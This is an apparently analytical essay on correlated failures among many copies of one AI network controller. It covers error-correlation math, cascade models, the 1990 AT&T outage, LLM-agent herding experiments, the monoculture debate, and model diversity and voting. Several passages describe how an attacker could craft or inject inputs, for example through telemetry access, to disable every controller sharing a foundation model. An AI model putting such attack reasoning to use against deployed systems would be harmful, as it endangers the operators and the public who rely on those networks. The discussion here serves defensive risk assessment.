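Controllers can also be wrong by degrees. Suppose each one forecasts the traffic in its own area, the error has variance σ², and the errors of any two controllers have correlation ρ. The network's planners care about the average error across all N areas. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, who tested language models as traders in a simulated market, write its variance as

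Var(average error) = (1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as N grows because errors in opposite directions cancel. The second doesn't depend on N at all.

| Controllers | Variance if ρ = 0 | Variance if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 σ² | 1.000 σ² |
| 10 | 0.100 σ² | 0.190 σ² |
| 100 | 0.010 σ² | 0.109 σ² |
| 1,000 | 0.001 σ² | 0.101 σ² |

If the errors of any two controllers have a correlation of 0.1, 100 controllers average out their errors about as well as nine independent ones would. No number of these correlated controllers can do better than ten independent ones, and going from 100 to 1,000 reduces the variance of the average error by only 7%. A modest correlation therefore matters far more in a large network than in a small one, even though it would be hard to notice by comparing any two controllers.

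### When someone chooses the input

Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive at random from normal use. Under that assumption, a very rare input adds little to the average failure probability, however many controllers it would disable. If one input in a billion defeats every version, it adds one billionth. But an attacker who finds that input and can produce it can choose when to send it, including when the network is busiest.

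Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, distinguish faulty updates from deliberate attacks on AI agents that share a foundation model. They treat a faulty update as a common shock that occurs at a random time, whereas an attacker chooses the quantities that chance would otherwise set. The frequency of attacks therefore also depends on how many agents share the model. If the reward grows with the number of agents while the cost of preparing the attack stays the same, a larger group is a better target. For example, an attack that costs 50 units to prepare and earns 1 unit per disabled controller loses money against 20 copies of a model and makes a profit against 100.

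This is a serious problem for the beta-factor model, in which β stays fixed as the group grows. If an operator estimates β in a trial with 20 controllers and then installs the same model at 100 sites, an attack that wasn't worthwhile before may become so. However, Nagaraj and Lee use only illustrative numbers and describe fitting the theory to real data as the main open problem.

### What to calculate instead

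It is better to calculate accidents and attacks separately. For accidents, the operator can go through the inventory and estimate two numbers for each shared item that more than 20 controllers use: q, the chance that the item develops a fault in a given month, and r, the chance that such a fault disables at least 21 controllers. The sum of q × r over all the items is an upper limit on the chance of an outage from these faults, since two faults in the same month cause only one outage. With invented figures for three of the items in the example network:

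| Shared item | Controllers | q | r | q × r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature file F | 100 | 0.2% | 50% | 0.10% |
| Runtime X 5.2 | 80 | 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Model M and its descendants | 60 | 0.1% | 20% | 0.02% |

The total is 0.17% a month, or about once every 49 years. File F accounts for more than half of the total, so this calculation also shows where to spend money, which a single β for the whole network does not.

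An operator can estimate q only roughly from its own records. If an item has run for 60 months without a common failure, its monthly chance of one could still be as high as 5% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the chance is below 0.1% at the same confidence would take about 3,000 months without one, or 250 years. Suppliers can shorten this by combining records from many customers, though sites that run the same file at the same time don't count as separate trials. When there are few records, the operator should give q as a range and calculate the total as a range too.

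For attacks, the operator should first ask how many controllers fail on the worst input an attacker could produce:

L = max over x in A of Σ f_i(x)

Here A is the set of altered inputs that a given level of access allows, and f_i(x) is 1 if controller i fails on x and 0 otherwise. If controllers receive different measurements, x is a single alteration applied to all of them. An attacker who can write to telemetry collector 1 and has found a weakness inherited from M might reach L = 40. The search methods used to test a pool of models give a lower bound on L, since a better attack may exist.

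An operator who multiplies L by the average failure rate will badly understate the risk, because L is not a probability. If L is above 20, the network's safety depends mainly on how hard it is to get the access that the attack requires. The operator can then compare designs by what an attacker would need to alter the measurements of 21 controllers, such as one stolen password or break-ins at two separately managed collectors.

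## Working out whether the failures will spread

A joint failure sets the size of the first loss. The damage can then grow in three ways:

- Load moves. Phones that lose their cell connect to others nearby, which may overload in turn.
- Measurements mislead. A wrong action changes what the neighbouring controllers measure, and they may then act wrongly too. In the chain that Chergui and colleagues constructed, a flood of connection requests made a busy cell look idle.
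- Restarts and retries coincide. Equipment that failed together tends to come back together, and customers whose requests failed all try again.

### Following the load

Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, calculate how load moves through a network of nodes, such as routers or power stations:

1. In each time step, every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of information or energy along the shortest path between them. The load L_j on node j is the number of these paths that pass through it.
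2. Each node has a fixed capacity in proportion to its initial load, C_j = (1 + α)L_j, where α is the headroom.
3. One node fails. The paths that used it take other routes, so the loads elsewhere change.
4. Every node whose load now exceeds its capacity fails as well.
5. The paths change again, and steps 4 and 5 repeat until no remaining node is overloaded.

In simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes, where a few nodes had many links, removing a random node usually did little harm. When every node had 20% more capacity than it normally needed, removing one of the most heavily loaded nodes disabled or cut off more than 3,000 others. Even with twice the normally needed capacity at every node, such a removal shrank the largest connected part of the network by more than 20%. In a network where every node had exactly three links, neither kind of removal caused a cascade, even with only 5% spare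 capacity. Average spare capacity is therefore a poor guide to the safety of a network with a few very busy hubs. *Cascade control and defense in complex networks* applies the same model to the loss of several heavily loaded nodes at once, which is closer to a common-cause failure.

The example network is simpler, because its areas are equal and lost traffic spreads evenly. If k of N areas fail, the N units of traffic fall on N − k survivors, which hold if

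N / (N − k) ≤ 1 + α, or k ≤ αN / (1 + α)

With N = 100 and α = 0.25, this gives the network's limit of 20 losses. The formula also gives the headroom needed to survive losing k controllers, which is k / (N − k). The network would need 67% headroom to survive losing the 40 controllers whose models suppliers A and B adapted from M, and 150% to survive losing all 60 whose models descend from M.

### When the load goes to the neighbours

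Now suppose that the 100 areas form a 10-by-10 grid, and that a failed area's load is split equally among whichever of its four neighbours still work. To avoid special cases at the border, areas on one edge count as neighbours of those on the opposite edge.

When one area fails, the load on each of its four neighbours rises to exactly 1.25, and they keep working. If two adjacent areas fail, each has only three working neighbours, and all six of these fail when their loads rise to 1.33. Each of the six passes at least a third of its load to every working neighbour, which then carries at least 1.44 and fails too. After nine rounds, every area has failed. Losing two areas that are not adjacent but share a neighbour has the same effect, because the shared neighbour's load rises to 1.5.

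Yet this network can also survive 20 losses, if no two of the lost areas touch or share a neighbour. Spacing them a chess knight's move apart achieves this, and every survivor then carries 1.25. It can therefore take as few as 2 losses or as many as 21 to bring down the network, depending on where they occur. The network survives losing all 20 of supplier A's controllers only if they are spaced this way.

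Independent failures also matter when the load spreads locally. Of the 99 other areas, 12 are close enough to a lost area that losing one of them too would start a cascade, so two random losses bring down the network 12% of the time. Exactly two controllers fail in 18% of months. If their outages overlap, these double failures alone would bring down the network in about 2% of months, compared with one month in 10²¹ when the load spreads evenly.

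These assumptions are harsh, because an overloaded cell usually slows down or turns some users away, and a phone can often reach more than four other cells. But the fixed links behind the cells can fail in a different pattern. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) uses Motter and Lai's model with 50% headroom, but has links fail instead of nodes. In its example the cascade was "strongly nonlocal", so checking only the links next to the break would have missed much of the damage. An operator therefore needs to model both the radio cells and the fixed links.

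### The AT&T failure of 15 January 1990

Failures can also spread from one machine to the next through things other than load. On 15 January 1990, about half the calls on AT&T's US long-distance network failed over nine hours. The network had 114 large computerised switches of one type, the 4ESS, and AT&T had installed the same software update on all of them in mid-December. The update was meant to give them quicker access to a backup for the signalling network, which carries the messages that set up calls.

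The update also changed how a switch recognised that another had recovered. Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development, explained the change in an article excerpted in Telephone World's *The Crash of the AT&T Network in 1990*. Under the old software, a recovered switch sent a message that it was working again, and its neighbours double-checked. Under the new software, it resumed sending calls, and its neighbours treated the first call message as proof of recovery.

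The official report, AT&T (1990), gives the sequence:

1. At about 2:30 p.m., a switch in New York had a minor hardware problem. It stopped accepting new calls during a routine reset of four to six seconds and notified the switches connected to it.
2. It then resumed sending calls. In each connected switch, the first call message caused a processor to start updating its record of which switches were working.
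3. A software flaw left this processor vulnerable for several seconds. If two call messages from New York arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other, they damaged its data, and it shut down to reset.
4. A duplicate processor took over. Another closely spaced pair of messages shut it down too, which cut the switch off from the signalling network.
5. The same thing happened in switch after switch. As Seese explained, each one that recovered began sending calls again and so exposed its own neighbours to the flaw.

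Burke (1995), in *All Circuits are Busy Now*, reproduces the flaw in simplified code. A "break" command made the program leave a larger block of instructions than the programmer intended, so it skipped the step that should have processed the message and overwrote data it still needed. Burke adds that a restarting switch sent out the calls that had built up during its reset, which made closely spaced messages more likely. He attributes the first reset to a switch near its load limit, but AT&T's own report, which attributes it to a hardware problem, is the better source.

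The outage needed both the shared flaw and a restart to trigger it. The flaw had been in every switch for a month without causing an outage like this, because it took effect only when a neighbouring switch restarted at a busy enough moment. The New York reset would have passed unnoticed if the other switches had not had the flaw. Because they did, each switch that failed could trigger failures in others. The duplicate processors gave little protection because they had the same flaw. There were fewer calls that day than on a normal Monday, but the spare capacity didn't help either.

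Suppose each restart disables R other switches on average. Outages multiply if R is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. AT&T's engineers tried their standard procedures without success, then suspended signalling traffic on the backup links. Fewer messages then reached the vulnerable processors, which presumably brought R below 1. The engineers cleared the last link at 11:30 p.m. They went back to the previous software the next day, and later reproduced the fault in a laboratory and corrected it.

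Sims (1990), in *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance*, reports that AT&T's rivals MCI and Sprint used the same switching technology and had no faults, but received a flood of calls from AT&T's customers. He also quotes a Hilton hotels spokeswoman as saying that getting through might take ten attempts. Burke's total of over 50 million blocked calls probably includes many repeated attempts, since Sims reports that a whole normal business day has 80 million calls.

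The pattern recurred in 1991, when telephone service failed in several parts of the United States. According to Time's *Communications Disconnected Part 2*, the supplier DSC Communications admitted that flaws in its signalling software had triggered the outages.

### Restarts and retries

A repaired network can overload again as its customers return, as Cloudflare's dashboard did when a backlog of logins reached it. Suppose one area of the example network has been down for ten minutes and all the requests from that time are still waiting. New requests arrive at 1 unit a minute and the area can handle 1.25, so it clears the backlog at 0.25 units a minute and needs 40 minutes to catch up. Catching up takes longer if some devices give up waiting and resend their requests.

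Identical retry rules concentrate the surge in requests. A thousand devices that lose service together and each wait exactly 30 seconds will all try again in the same second.

Software agents can produce such a surge even when nothing has failed. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 language-model agents one job each and a choice of two servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two, so a perfect split would have finished all the jobs in two rounds. In one test, the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 chose A, the ten that A rejected all switched to B, and the eight that B rejected all went back to A. All 12 groups did this and took four rounds to finish. When the researchers hid the request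 counts, most rejected agents tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

### Wrong beliefs that spread by message

Controllers that exchange their conclusions can pass on errors without moving any load. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2026) simulated four agents searching a grid of 2,500 squares for a target. When the agents sent one another a summary of their beliefs at every step, they counted the same evidence repeatedly and could become confident about the wrong square. This would have looked like good coordination if judged by how closely their beliefs matched. When each agent instead sent a message only after its own uncertainty had changed noticeably, the agents sent over 98% fewer messages and reached false agreement less often than under the other methods.

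The agents used simple rules for combining beliefs, so the result may not apply to learned controllers. It is still a good reason not to count it as independent confirmation when several controllers agree about where the load is.

### Identical choices without a fault

Suppose 100 controllers can each send traffic over link 1 or link 2, and a minute-old report shows link 1 at 70% of capacity and link 2 at 40%. Because the controllers are identical, they all move their traffic to link 2. The next report shows link 2 overloaded and link 1 empty, so they all move back. Each move would have been right for any one controller acting alone, but the reports are delayed, so no controller receives data on the others' moves until all of them have moved.

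Keshvadi (2025), in *Performance Analysis of Dynamic Equilibria in Joint Path Selection and Congestion Control*, studies a less extreme case. In each round, every agent that isn't on the least-loaded path moves there with probability m. The newcomers usually make that path the most loaded one in the next round, so the paths take turns at being overcrowded. With P paths, the share of agents on the path that is p places below the most crowded settles at

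m(1 − m)^p / (1 − (1 − m)^P)

For two paths, the more crowded one holds a share of 1 / (2 − m). With 100 controllers that each send the same amount of traffic, this gives:

| Chance of moving, m | Controllers on the crowded path | On the other |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53 | 47 |
| 40% | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 |

If each path can carry 25% more than an even split, it has room for 62.5 controllers' traffic, and the crowded path overloads once m exceeds 40%. According to the formula, the agents spread out less evenly as m rises, although Keshvadi writes that they spread out more evenly.

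More paths help only if the agents can check them. In simulations with 500 agents and m = 10%, the swings shrank by up to 40% when there were 50 paths. When each agent could check only five paths at a time, a lasting imbalance replaced the swings, with some paths mostly idle and others repeatedly overloaded. Keshvadi assumes that the paths are identical and that all agents react at the same moment, and notes that on the internet, differences in timing would weaken the effect. Copies of one controller that receive telemetry on a fixed schedule fit the timing assumption much better.

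### Fifty agents and two roads

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested the effect with language models. In each group, 50 agents, all running on a small GPT-5.4 model, chose between two identical roads every day. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of agents on that road, so an even split gave a 60-minute trip. Choosing by coin toss would have averaged 60.8 minutes. All agents knew their own recent travel times, and the researchers varied what other information they received.

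| Daily message | Average travel time | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | almost all switch roads every day |
| Both roads' times from the day before | 71 minutes | smaller swings |
| Name of the less crowded road | 64 minutes | close to an even split |
| The same, with a warning that many others may switch to it | 95 minutes | about 96% stay on one road |

After the warning, most agents avoided the emptier road, often explaining that others would switch to it. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the crowded road took 95 minutes and could have cut this to 26 by switching alone. None of the ten groups broke out of this pattern within 100 days. Claude and Gemini models shifted in the same direction but did not stay concentrated on one road, and all-human groups stayed close to an even split.

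The researchers also simulated a simple learning rule that favours whichever road has been faster, which is probably closer to a trained network controller than a language model is. Reporting both roads' times reduced the GPT agents' imbalance from 0.48 to 0.23 but raised the learning rule's from 0.06 to 0.44, where 0 is an even split and 0.5 is everyone on one road. An operator therefore can't assume that a report which evens out traffic with one kind of controller will do so with another.

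### Independent randomness

Sharing a policy doesn't by itself make controllers act together. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, point out that N agents can safely use the same random policy if each draws independently. If a resource can serve C agents and each requests it with probability C/N, demand matches capacity on average and varies predictably. The danger comes when agents sharing a policy reason deterministically from the same history, because their choices are then correlated and, like correlated forecast errors, don't cancel out.

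Suppose 100 controllers each choose between two links with equal probability, and each link can carry traffic from 62 of them. If their choices are independent, the number choosing a given link has a standard deviation of 5, and that link overloads in about 0.6% of rounds. If each pair of choices has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation rises to 16.5 and the link overloads in roughly 22% of rounds, assuming the totals follow a bell curve.

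Mori and Johnson's experiments are only weak evidence for this explanation. They ran 43 games with three or four language-model agents. With four agents and capacity for two, larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, compared with 31.25% for independent random choices. But the games differed in other ways, such as the personalities described in the prompts, and some agents may simply have requested the resource too often. In games with capacity for one and three agents that all had an optimistic personality, the agents overloaded the resource in 89% of rounds, although their choices were almost uncorrelated. Three agents that each independently requested the resource 90% of the time would have overloaded it in 97% of rounds.

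Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, compared groups of seven agents. When there was capacity for fewer than half of them, identical agents making independent random choices caused the least overload, and identical agents that also learned from experience caused the most. Diverse agents that learned did best when capacity was ample. But the comparison favours the random agents, because Johnson set their probability to capacity divided by the number of agents (C/N), while the other agents did not know the capacity.

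The server experiments by Ezaki and colleagues isolate the effect of randomness better. In one test, nine agents had a last chance to finish their jobs, with room for six on server A and two on server B. They had identical instructions and couldn't see one another's choices. With four of the five models, the agents sent nearly every request to A and finished about six of a possible eight jobs. Nine independent agents that each chose A with probability 0.74 would have finished 7.40 on average.

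The researchers then added a random number to each agent's input without explaining what it was for. When every agent had a different number, GPT-6.1 Sol's average rose from 6.00 jobs to 7.25, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rose from 5.04 to 7.25. When all nine agents in a group had the same number, Sol's average fell to 5.12. Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A every time, whatever number it received.

Randomness helps only if it differs between controllers and affects their actions. Mori and Johnson suggest letting a language model set the probabilities while separate software makes the random choice, so that the choice would not depend on how the model treats a number in its input. The copies also need different random seeds, because identical copies with the same seed and input will make the same choice.

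### What to simulate before deployment

The operator should run many copies of the real model in an emulator of its own network, since a test of one copy can't reveal any of these effects. Four kinds of run are useful:

- Remove every controller that depends on one shared item in the inventory, all at once, in their real locations and at the busiest hour. Follow the load until no more areas fail, and record the final loss as well as the first.
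- Restart the failed group with its backlog and realistic retries, and count how many other controllers each restart disables. An average close to 1 is already a warning, because heavier traffic could push it higher.
- Run the network with no fault at all, first with a few copies and then with the full number, and vary the age of the telemetry.
- Give one controller a false belief about load and see how many others adopt it.

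The copies should receive their inputs in the same format as they will in service. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, placed 17 agents on a circle and told each one the others' positions. When the positions were given as a short numerical summary, GPT-5.4 mini agents lined up in all 12 runs in which their moves could draw them together. When they were given as a histogram, the agents never lined up. Claude agents did the reverse when each move had a larger effect. A neural network that reads only numbers may be less sensitive to presentation, but changing which measurements it receives could still change how the group behaves.

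Alarms on individual controllers can miss a cascade. In 1990, each AT&T switch that shut down was following a routine meant to protect the network. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, accordingly recommend shared monitoring that can detect related anomalies across a system. For network controllers, the signs to look for, both in the emulator and in service, are:

- Too many identical actions at once. If each of 100 independent controllers switches off a cell in 5% of intervals, about five should do so in any one interval, and 15 should be extremely rare. The comparison should use the normal rate for that time of day, because quiet hours affect all of them.
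- Load that swings between neighbouring cells or links with each new report, or one that stays crowded while another with room stays idle.
- Resets that follow a neighbour's recovery within seconds.
- Retries that make up a growing share of requests while the number of completed requests falls.

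## Using different models in different places

If different areas run different models, one flaw can no longer disable all 100 controllers. But the operator has more models to buy, test and protect, and at least one of them is more likely to fail in a given month. Security specialists have argued about this trade-off since the early 2000s, at first about office computers.

### The monoculture debate

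A software monoculture is a population of computers that nearly all run the same programs. In 2003 Daniel Geer and six colleagues warned in *CyberInsecurity* that one attack could reach every computer in such a population. In *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, Geer (2003) compared monocultures in software to those in farming, where land with a single crop needs ever more energy and fertiliser. Bradner (2004) estimated that if an organisation used operating systems from ten vendors that share no code, an attack on one would threaten only about 10% of its machines. He thought this would make little difference in practice, because it would be next to impossible to find more than three such systems.

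In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) identified three weaknesses in the report he had co-written. Computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, updates and surroundings, which helps explain why the Storm worm reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Diversity also costs money and requires expertise, and one system secured by experts can be safer than two maintained by less skilled staff. Finally, two or three products offer little variety, and an attacker can try to get in through any of them.

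His point about natural variation applies less well to network controllers. An operator deliberately installs the same weights, settings and updates at every site, so the copies differ mainly in the measurements they receive. His points about cost and numbers still apply fully.

Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, also argued that the usual warning oversimplifies. They had run a workshop in 2007 for the US Air Force, which planned to put almost identical software on all its desktop computers. The workshop's report, Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, distinguishes three kinds of attack:

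- A configuration attack exploits a mistake in how someone set up a machine. A monoculture helps here, because experts can prepare one setup with great care.
- A technology attack exploits a flaw in the software itself. A monoculture makes this worse, because every machine has the flaw.
- A trust attack exploits one machine's confidence in another. Diversity can make this worse, because a varied group is more likely to include one machine that the attacker can take over and use against the rest.

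The workshop's participants believed configuration attacks were the most common, but had no data on this. They advised the Air Force to go ahead with the monoculture and add automated diversity, in which a tool randomly rearranges each copy of a program in memory. An attack written for one arrangement then usually crashes the other copies instead of taking control of them.

That remedy does little for network controllers. A crash protects secrets, but it takes the controller out of service. Rearranging a program also leaves its decisions unchanged, so two copies of a neural network that store their weights in different orders still make the same mistake on the same misleading input. To protect against a weakness in a model, the operator needs models that decide differently.

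### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Bradner's 10% assumes that separately made products have separate flaws. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1986. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

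Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct at least 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The result rules out independence for these programs, so an engineer can't safely multiply their individual failure rates. Joint failures were about ten times as common as independence predicts, but that ratio may not hold for other programs, since this was one small task and the programmers were students. Diversity still helped. From the published counts, a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs would fail on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for the average single program, which makes failure 19 times rarer. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one input in a million, making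 failure 640 times rarer.

Suppliers of network controllers probably have more in common than those students did. They may use the same simulators, public data and base models, and work from similar specifications.

### What an operator can vary

| What differs | What this can remove | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | Mistakes that depend on chance during training | Digit classifiers that differed only in this shared more weaknesses than a pool with varied designs |
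| Training data | Blind spots for conditions missing from one data set | Mainly theoretical |
| Design | Weaknesses tied to one kind of component | Varied designs helped the digit classifiers, but attacks still transferred between intrusion detectors |
| Objective | Mistakes that one goal encourages, such as switching cells off too readily to save power | Little direct measurement |
| Supplier | Shared update servers, staff and training methods | Language models from different companies agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points less often |
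| Fixed rules instead of a learned policy | Weaknesses in weights and training data | Follows from the design, but the rules may read the same faulty telemetry |

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains why a new random start removes some shared mistakes and leaves others. Let q be the chance that a training run produces a model that fails on a particular input. If k models learn from k independent data sets, the chance that they all fail on that input is q^k. If they learn from one data set with different random starts, the chance depends on why they fail.

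Some failures depend mainly on the random start. Let ρ be the highest chance, for any input, that two runs with the same random start but different samples of data disagree about it. If q is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible data sets,

P(all k models fail) ≤ (2q + √ρ)^k

With q = 5%, ρ = 1% and five models, the limit is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. However, the minimum amount of data needed to achieve a given ρ grows roughly in proportion to 1/ρ², so training each model on its own data usually takes less.

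Other failures come from gaps in the training data, which different random starts cannot fill. Suppose a certain kind of interference appears in one record out of 1,000. A data set of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no examples, in which case five models trained on it would all have the same blind spot. With 3,000 records the chance falls to 5%, and with 6,900 to 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that for some problems, reducing the chance of joint failure to γ requires an amount of data that grows with log(1/γ).

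When the total amount of data is fixed, Cohen and colleagues suggest that splitting it between models can reduce joint failure. This suits a loan applicant who can try several banks and needs only one approval, but it can be bad for a network. The example network needs at least four of its five equal groups working. If an operator splits 5,000 records evenly among five models, there is about a 60% chance that at least two of them have no examples of the interference in their training data. If all five train on all 5,000 records, the chance that they have no examples is only 0.7%. Splitting the data makes sense only if each part is large enough to cover the rare conditions that matter.

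Building different models on the same base model adds another shared risk. Suppose one base model in ten has a blind spot that passes to every model built on it. The chance that five models all have the blind spot is then 10% if they share a base, compared with 0.001% if their bases come from independent training runs.

Randomness at run time can keep identical controllers from all choosing the same link, but it does little about a blind spot they share. Ganesh and colleagues found that new random seeds varied the output of teams of language-model agents only superficially and did not make the agents less prone to shared failures.

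### Training models to fail differently

Instead of hoping that separate training runs will produce different weaknesses, a developer can train several models together and penalise them for sharing weaknesses. Three methods for image classifiers were influential around 2020:

- ADP (2019) rewards models for disagreeing about the wrong answers while they all still favour the right one.
- DVERGE (2020) finds features that mislead one model and trains the others to classify images correctly despite those features.
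- TRS (2021) penalises models whose errors grow in similar directions when the input changes slightly, because an attack on one would then tend to work on the other. It also makes each model respond more smoothly to such changes.

Stronger attacks largely defeated ADP within about a year, a good reason to be careful with early claims for any such method. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues discuss all three as earlier work but relied on ordinary differences in training and design to make their own pools diverse, so their results don't show whether these methods would increase the number of attacks needed to break a pool of network controllers. Cohen and colleagues still list training objectives that directly penalise joint errors as future work.

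The methods also require one developer to train all the models together. Five competing suppliers are unlikely to agree to that, and a single developer would probably use the same data, code and update server for all five models.

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning have the related aim of making team members behave differently. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning*, compared simulated robots that shared weights with robots that each had their own. Robots with shared weights could sometimes infer different roles from their observations, but this was unreliable when the observations were noisy. Teams with separate weights handled the noise better.

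A later method, DiCo (2024), lets the designer choose how much the agents differ. Each agent's action is the sum of a shared part and an individual part:

action of agent i = shared(o) + (d / D) × individual_i(o)

where o is the observation, D is the average difference that the individual parts currently produce between agents' actions, and d is the difference the designer wants. Setting d to zero makes the agents identical.

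Agents that behave differently can still have the same weaknesses. A false measurement that distorts the part of the model they share shifts every agent's action in the same way, even if the actions still differ. An operator would have to attack the trained policies to find out how much protection the variety gives.

### Five groups of 20

Suppose the operator divides the example network into equal groups, each with its own model. Each model fails in 1% of months, independently of the others, and disables its whole group. With five groups of 20, the chance that at least one fails is

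1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

The network can survive the loss of one group, so an overload requires at least two failures in the same month:

1 − 0.99⁵ − 5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴ = 0.098%

This is about a tenth of the risk with one shared model. The number of groups matters a great deal:

| Groups | Controllers in each | Chance of losing at least one group | Chance of overload | Average interval between overloads |
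|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 8 years |
| 2 | 50 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 4 years |
| 4 | 25 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 2 years |
| 5 | 20 | 4.9% | 0.098% | 85 years |
| 10 | 10 | 9.6% | 0.011% | 730 years |

In this network, dividing the controllers among two or four models is worse than using one for all of them, because each group is still large enough to overload the rest if it fails, and there are more models that can fail. Schneier thought two products were little better than one, but here using two models doubles the risk. Diversity begins to help only when the network can keep running after losing any one group.

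In every row, the network loses an average of one controller a month. More groups make failures smaller and more frequent, which helps because the damage rises sharply when more than 20 controllers fail at once.

However, five groups leave no margin. If headroom falls from 25% to 24%, the network can lose only 19 controllers, so any group failure causes an overload. The monthly risk is then 4.9%, almost five times the risk with one model. With ten groups and the same headroom, the risk is 0.43%. An operator should choose the number of groups for the busiest hour and make each group comfortably smaller than the loss the network can survive then.

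Where each model runs also matters, because a failed cell's traffic goes mostly to neighbouring cells. In the 10-by-10 grid, suppose the five models are numbered 0 to 4, and the area in row r and column c uses the model whose number is the remainder when c + 2r is divided by 5. Each area and its four neighbours then use five different models. If one model fails, each surviving area has exactly one failed neighbour and carries 1.25 units, so no more areas fail. If each model instead runs two adjacent rows, one model's failure doubles the load on the rows beside it and starts a cascade. Buying one model per region is simpler to manage, but it concentrates each model's failures in one place.

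### What a common teacher does to the gain

Now suppose that some of the models learned from the same teacher model, and that a fixed share of each one's failures comes from faults they all inherited from it. Such a fault disables all the groups that use those models at once. Each model still fails in 1% of months overall.

| Models with the same teacher | Share of their failures due to the teacher | Chance of overload | Average interval |
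|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.098% | 85 years |
| All five | 10% | 0.18% | 46 years |
| All five | 50% | 0.52% | 16 years |
| A, B and C | 50% | 0.55% | 15 years |
| A and B | 50% | 0.56% | 15 years |

Even a 10% share nearly doubles the risk. At a 50% share, two related models are about as dangerous as five, because losing two groups is enough to bring down the network.

In the inventory, the models from suppliers A, B and C all descend from M. Replacing only C's model with an unrelated one would not reduce the risk from M's faults, because A's and B's models would still fail together. The operator would also have to replace A's or B's. The shares in the table are invented, and distillation experiments suggest that models inherit only some of a teacher's weaknesses, so the operator should measure the overlap between the actual models before replacing any.

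### Several models at every site

Different models can also run side by side at each site and vote. Dynamic heterogeneous redundancy, which Wu Jiangxing and colleagues developed in China, applies this idea to routers, name servers and other network equipment:

1. The equipment sends each input to several programs that do the same job but have different designs.
2. A voting program compares their outputs and passes on the majority's answer.
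3. If one program disagrees, the equipment takes it out of service and resets or replaces it.
4. At intervals, the equipment also swaps in programs from a larger pool, so an attacker can't study a fixed set.

The developers of such equipment have invited people to attack it in public hacking contests, which can uncover weaknesses but don't provide a failure rate. Knight and Leveson's counts give a better idea of what voting can achieve, at least for accidental failures.

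In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make a general case for combining models, though they mostly discuss hiring. Critics fear that if every firm uses the same algorithm, the same people will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that with 90 jobs for 100 candidates, ten people will be left without work whether the firms use one algorithm or 90.

That reply doesn't apply to a network, because the number of controllers that fail in a given month isn't fixed. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that diversity helps more people find work if each firm hires everyone above a fixed score, because the number of jobs can then vary.

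Their argument about information is more relevant. They simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates using imperfect estimates of each candidate's quality. Firms with separate estimates hired better people than firms that all used one equally accurate estimate. But firms that all used the average of the separate estimates did best. Sharing that average is still a monoculture, although its one algorithm draws on many sources.

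For the example network, the calculation supports them:

| Arrangement | Models that must fail together | Chance of overload |
|---|---|---|
| One model everywhere | 1 of 1 | 1% |
| Five groups, one model each | 2 of 5 | 0.098% |
| Three models voting at every site | 2 of 3 | 0.030% |
| Five models voting at every site | 3 of 5 | 0.001% |

These figures rest on two doubtful assumptions, that failures are independent and that the voting program never fails. Every site would run the same voting program, so even a 0.1% monthly chance of a fault in it would outweigh voting's advantage over separate groups. Attacks can also cause most of the voting models to err at once, as often happened when Alatawi combined intrusion detectors by vote.

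Voting is also harder for controllers than for classifiers. Two healthy controllers may reasonably choose different actions, such as lowering a handover margin and tilting an antenna, so a disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong. If two controllers make the same mistake, the voting program will discard the correct answer. Every site must run all the models within the time limit, which may be 10 milliseconds. Hedden and Raghavan themselves question whether combining many algorithms is practical, because someone must first build them all and supply them with data.

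In their simulations, separate groups were also more likely to find the better of two options. Decision-makers who share all their results may abandon a good option after a few unlucky trials and never learn that it was good. Controllers that keep learning in service could benefit from separation in the same way, since one group might continue testing a setting that the others had dropped.

### When controllers share more than a model

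Two studies of simulated financial markets question whether buying models from more suppliers reduces the main risk. Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 market scenarios, removed the part of each trading decision explained by the gap between price and true value, and compared what remained for every pair of models. More capable models behaved more alike, while having the same provider made no statistically significant difference. They concluded that mixing providers doesn't address the main driver of correlated failure.

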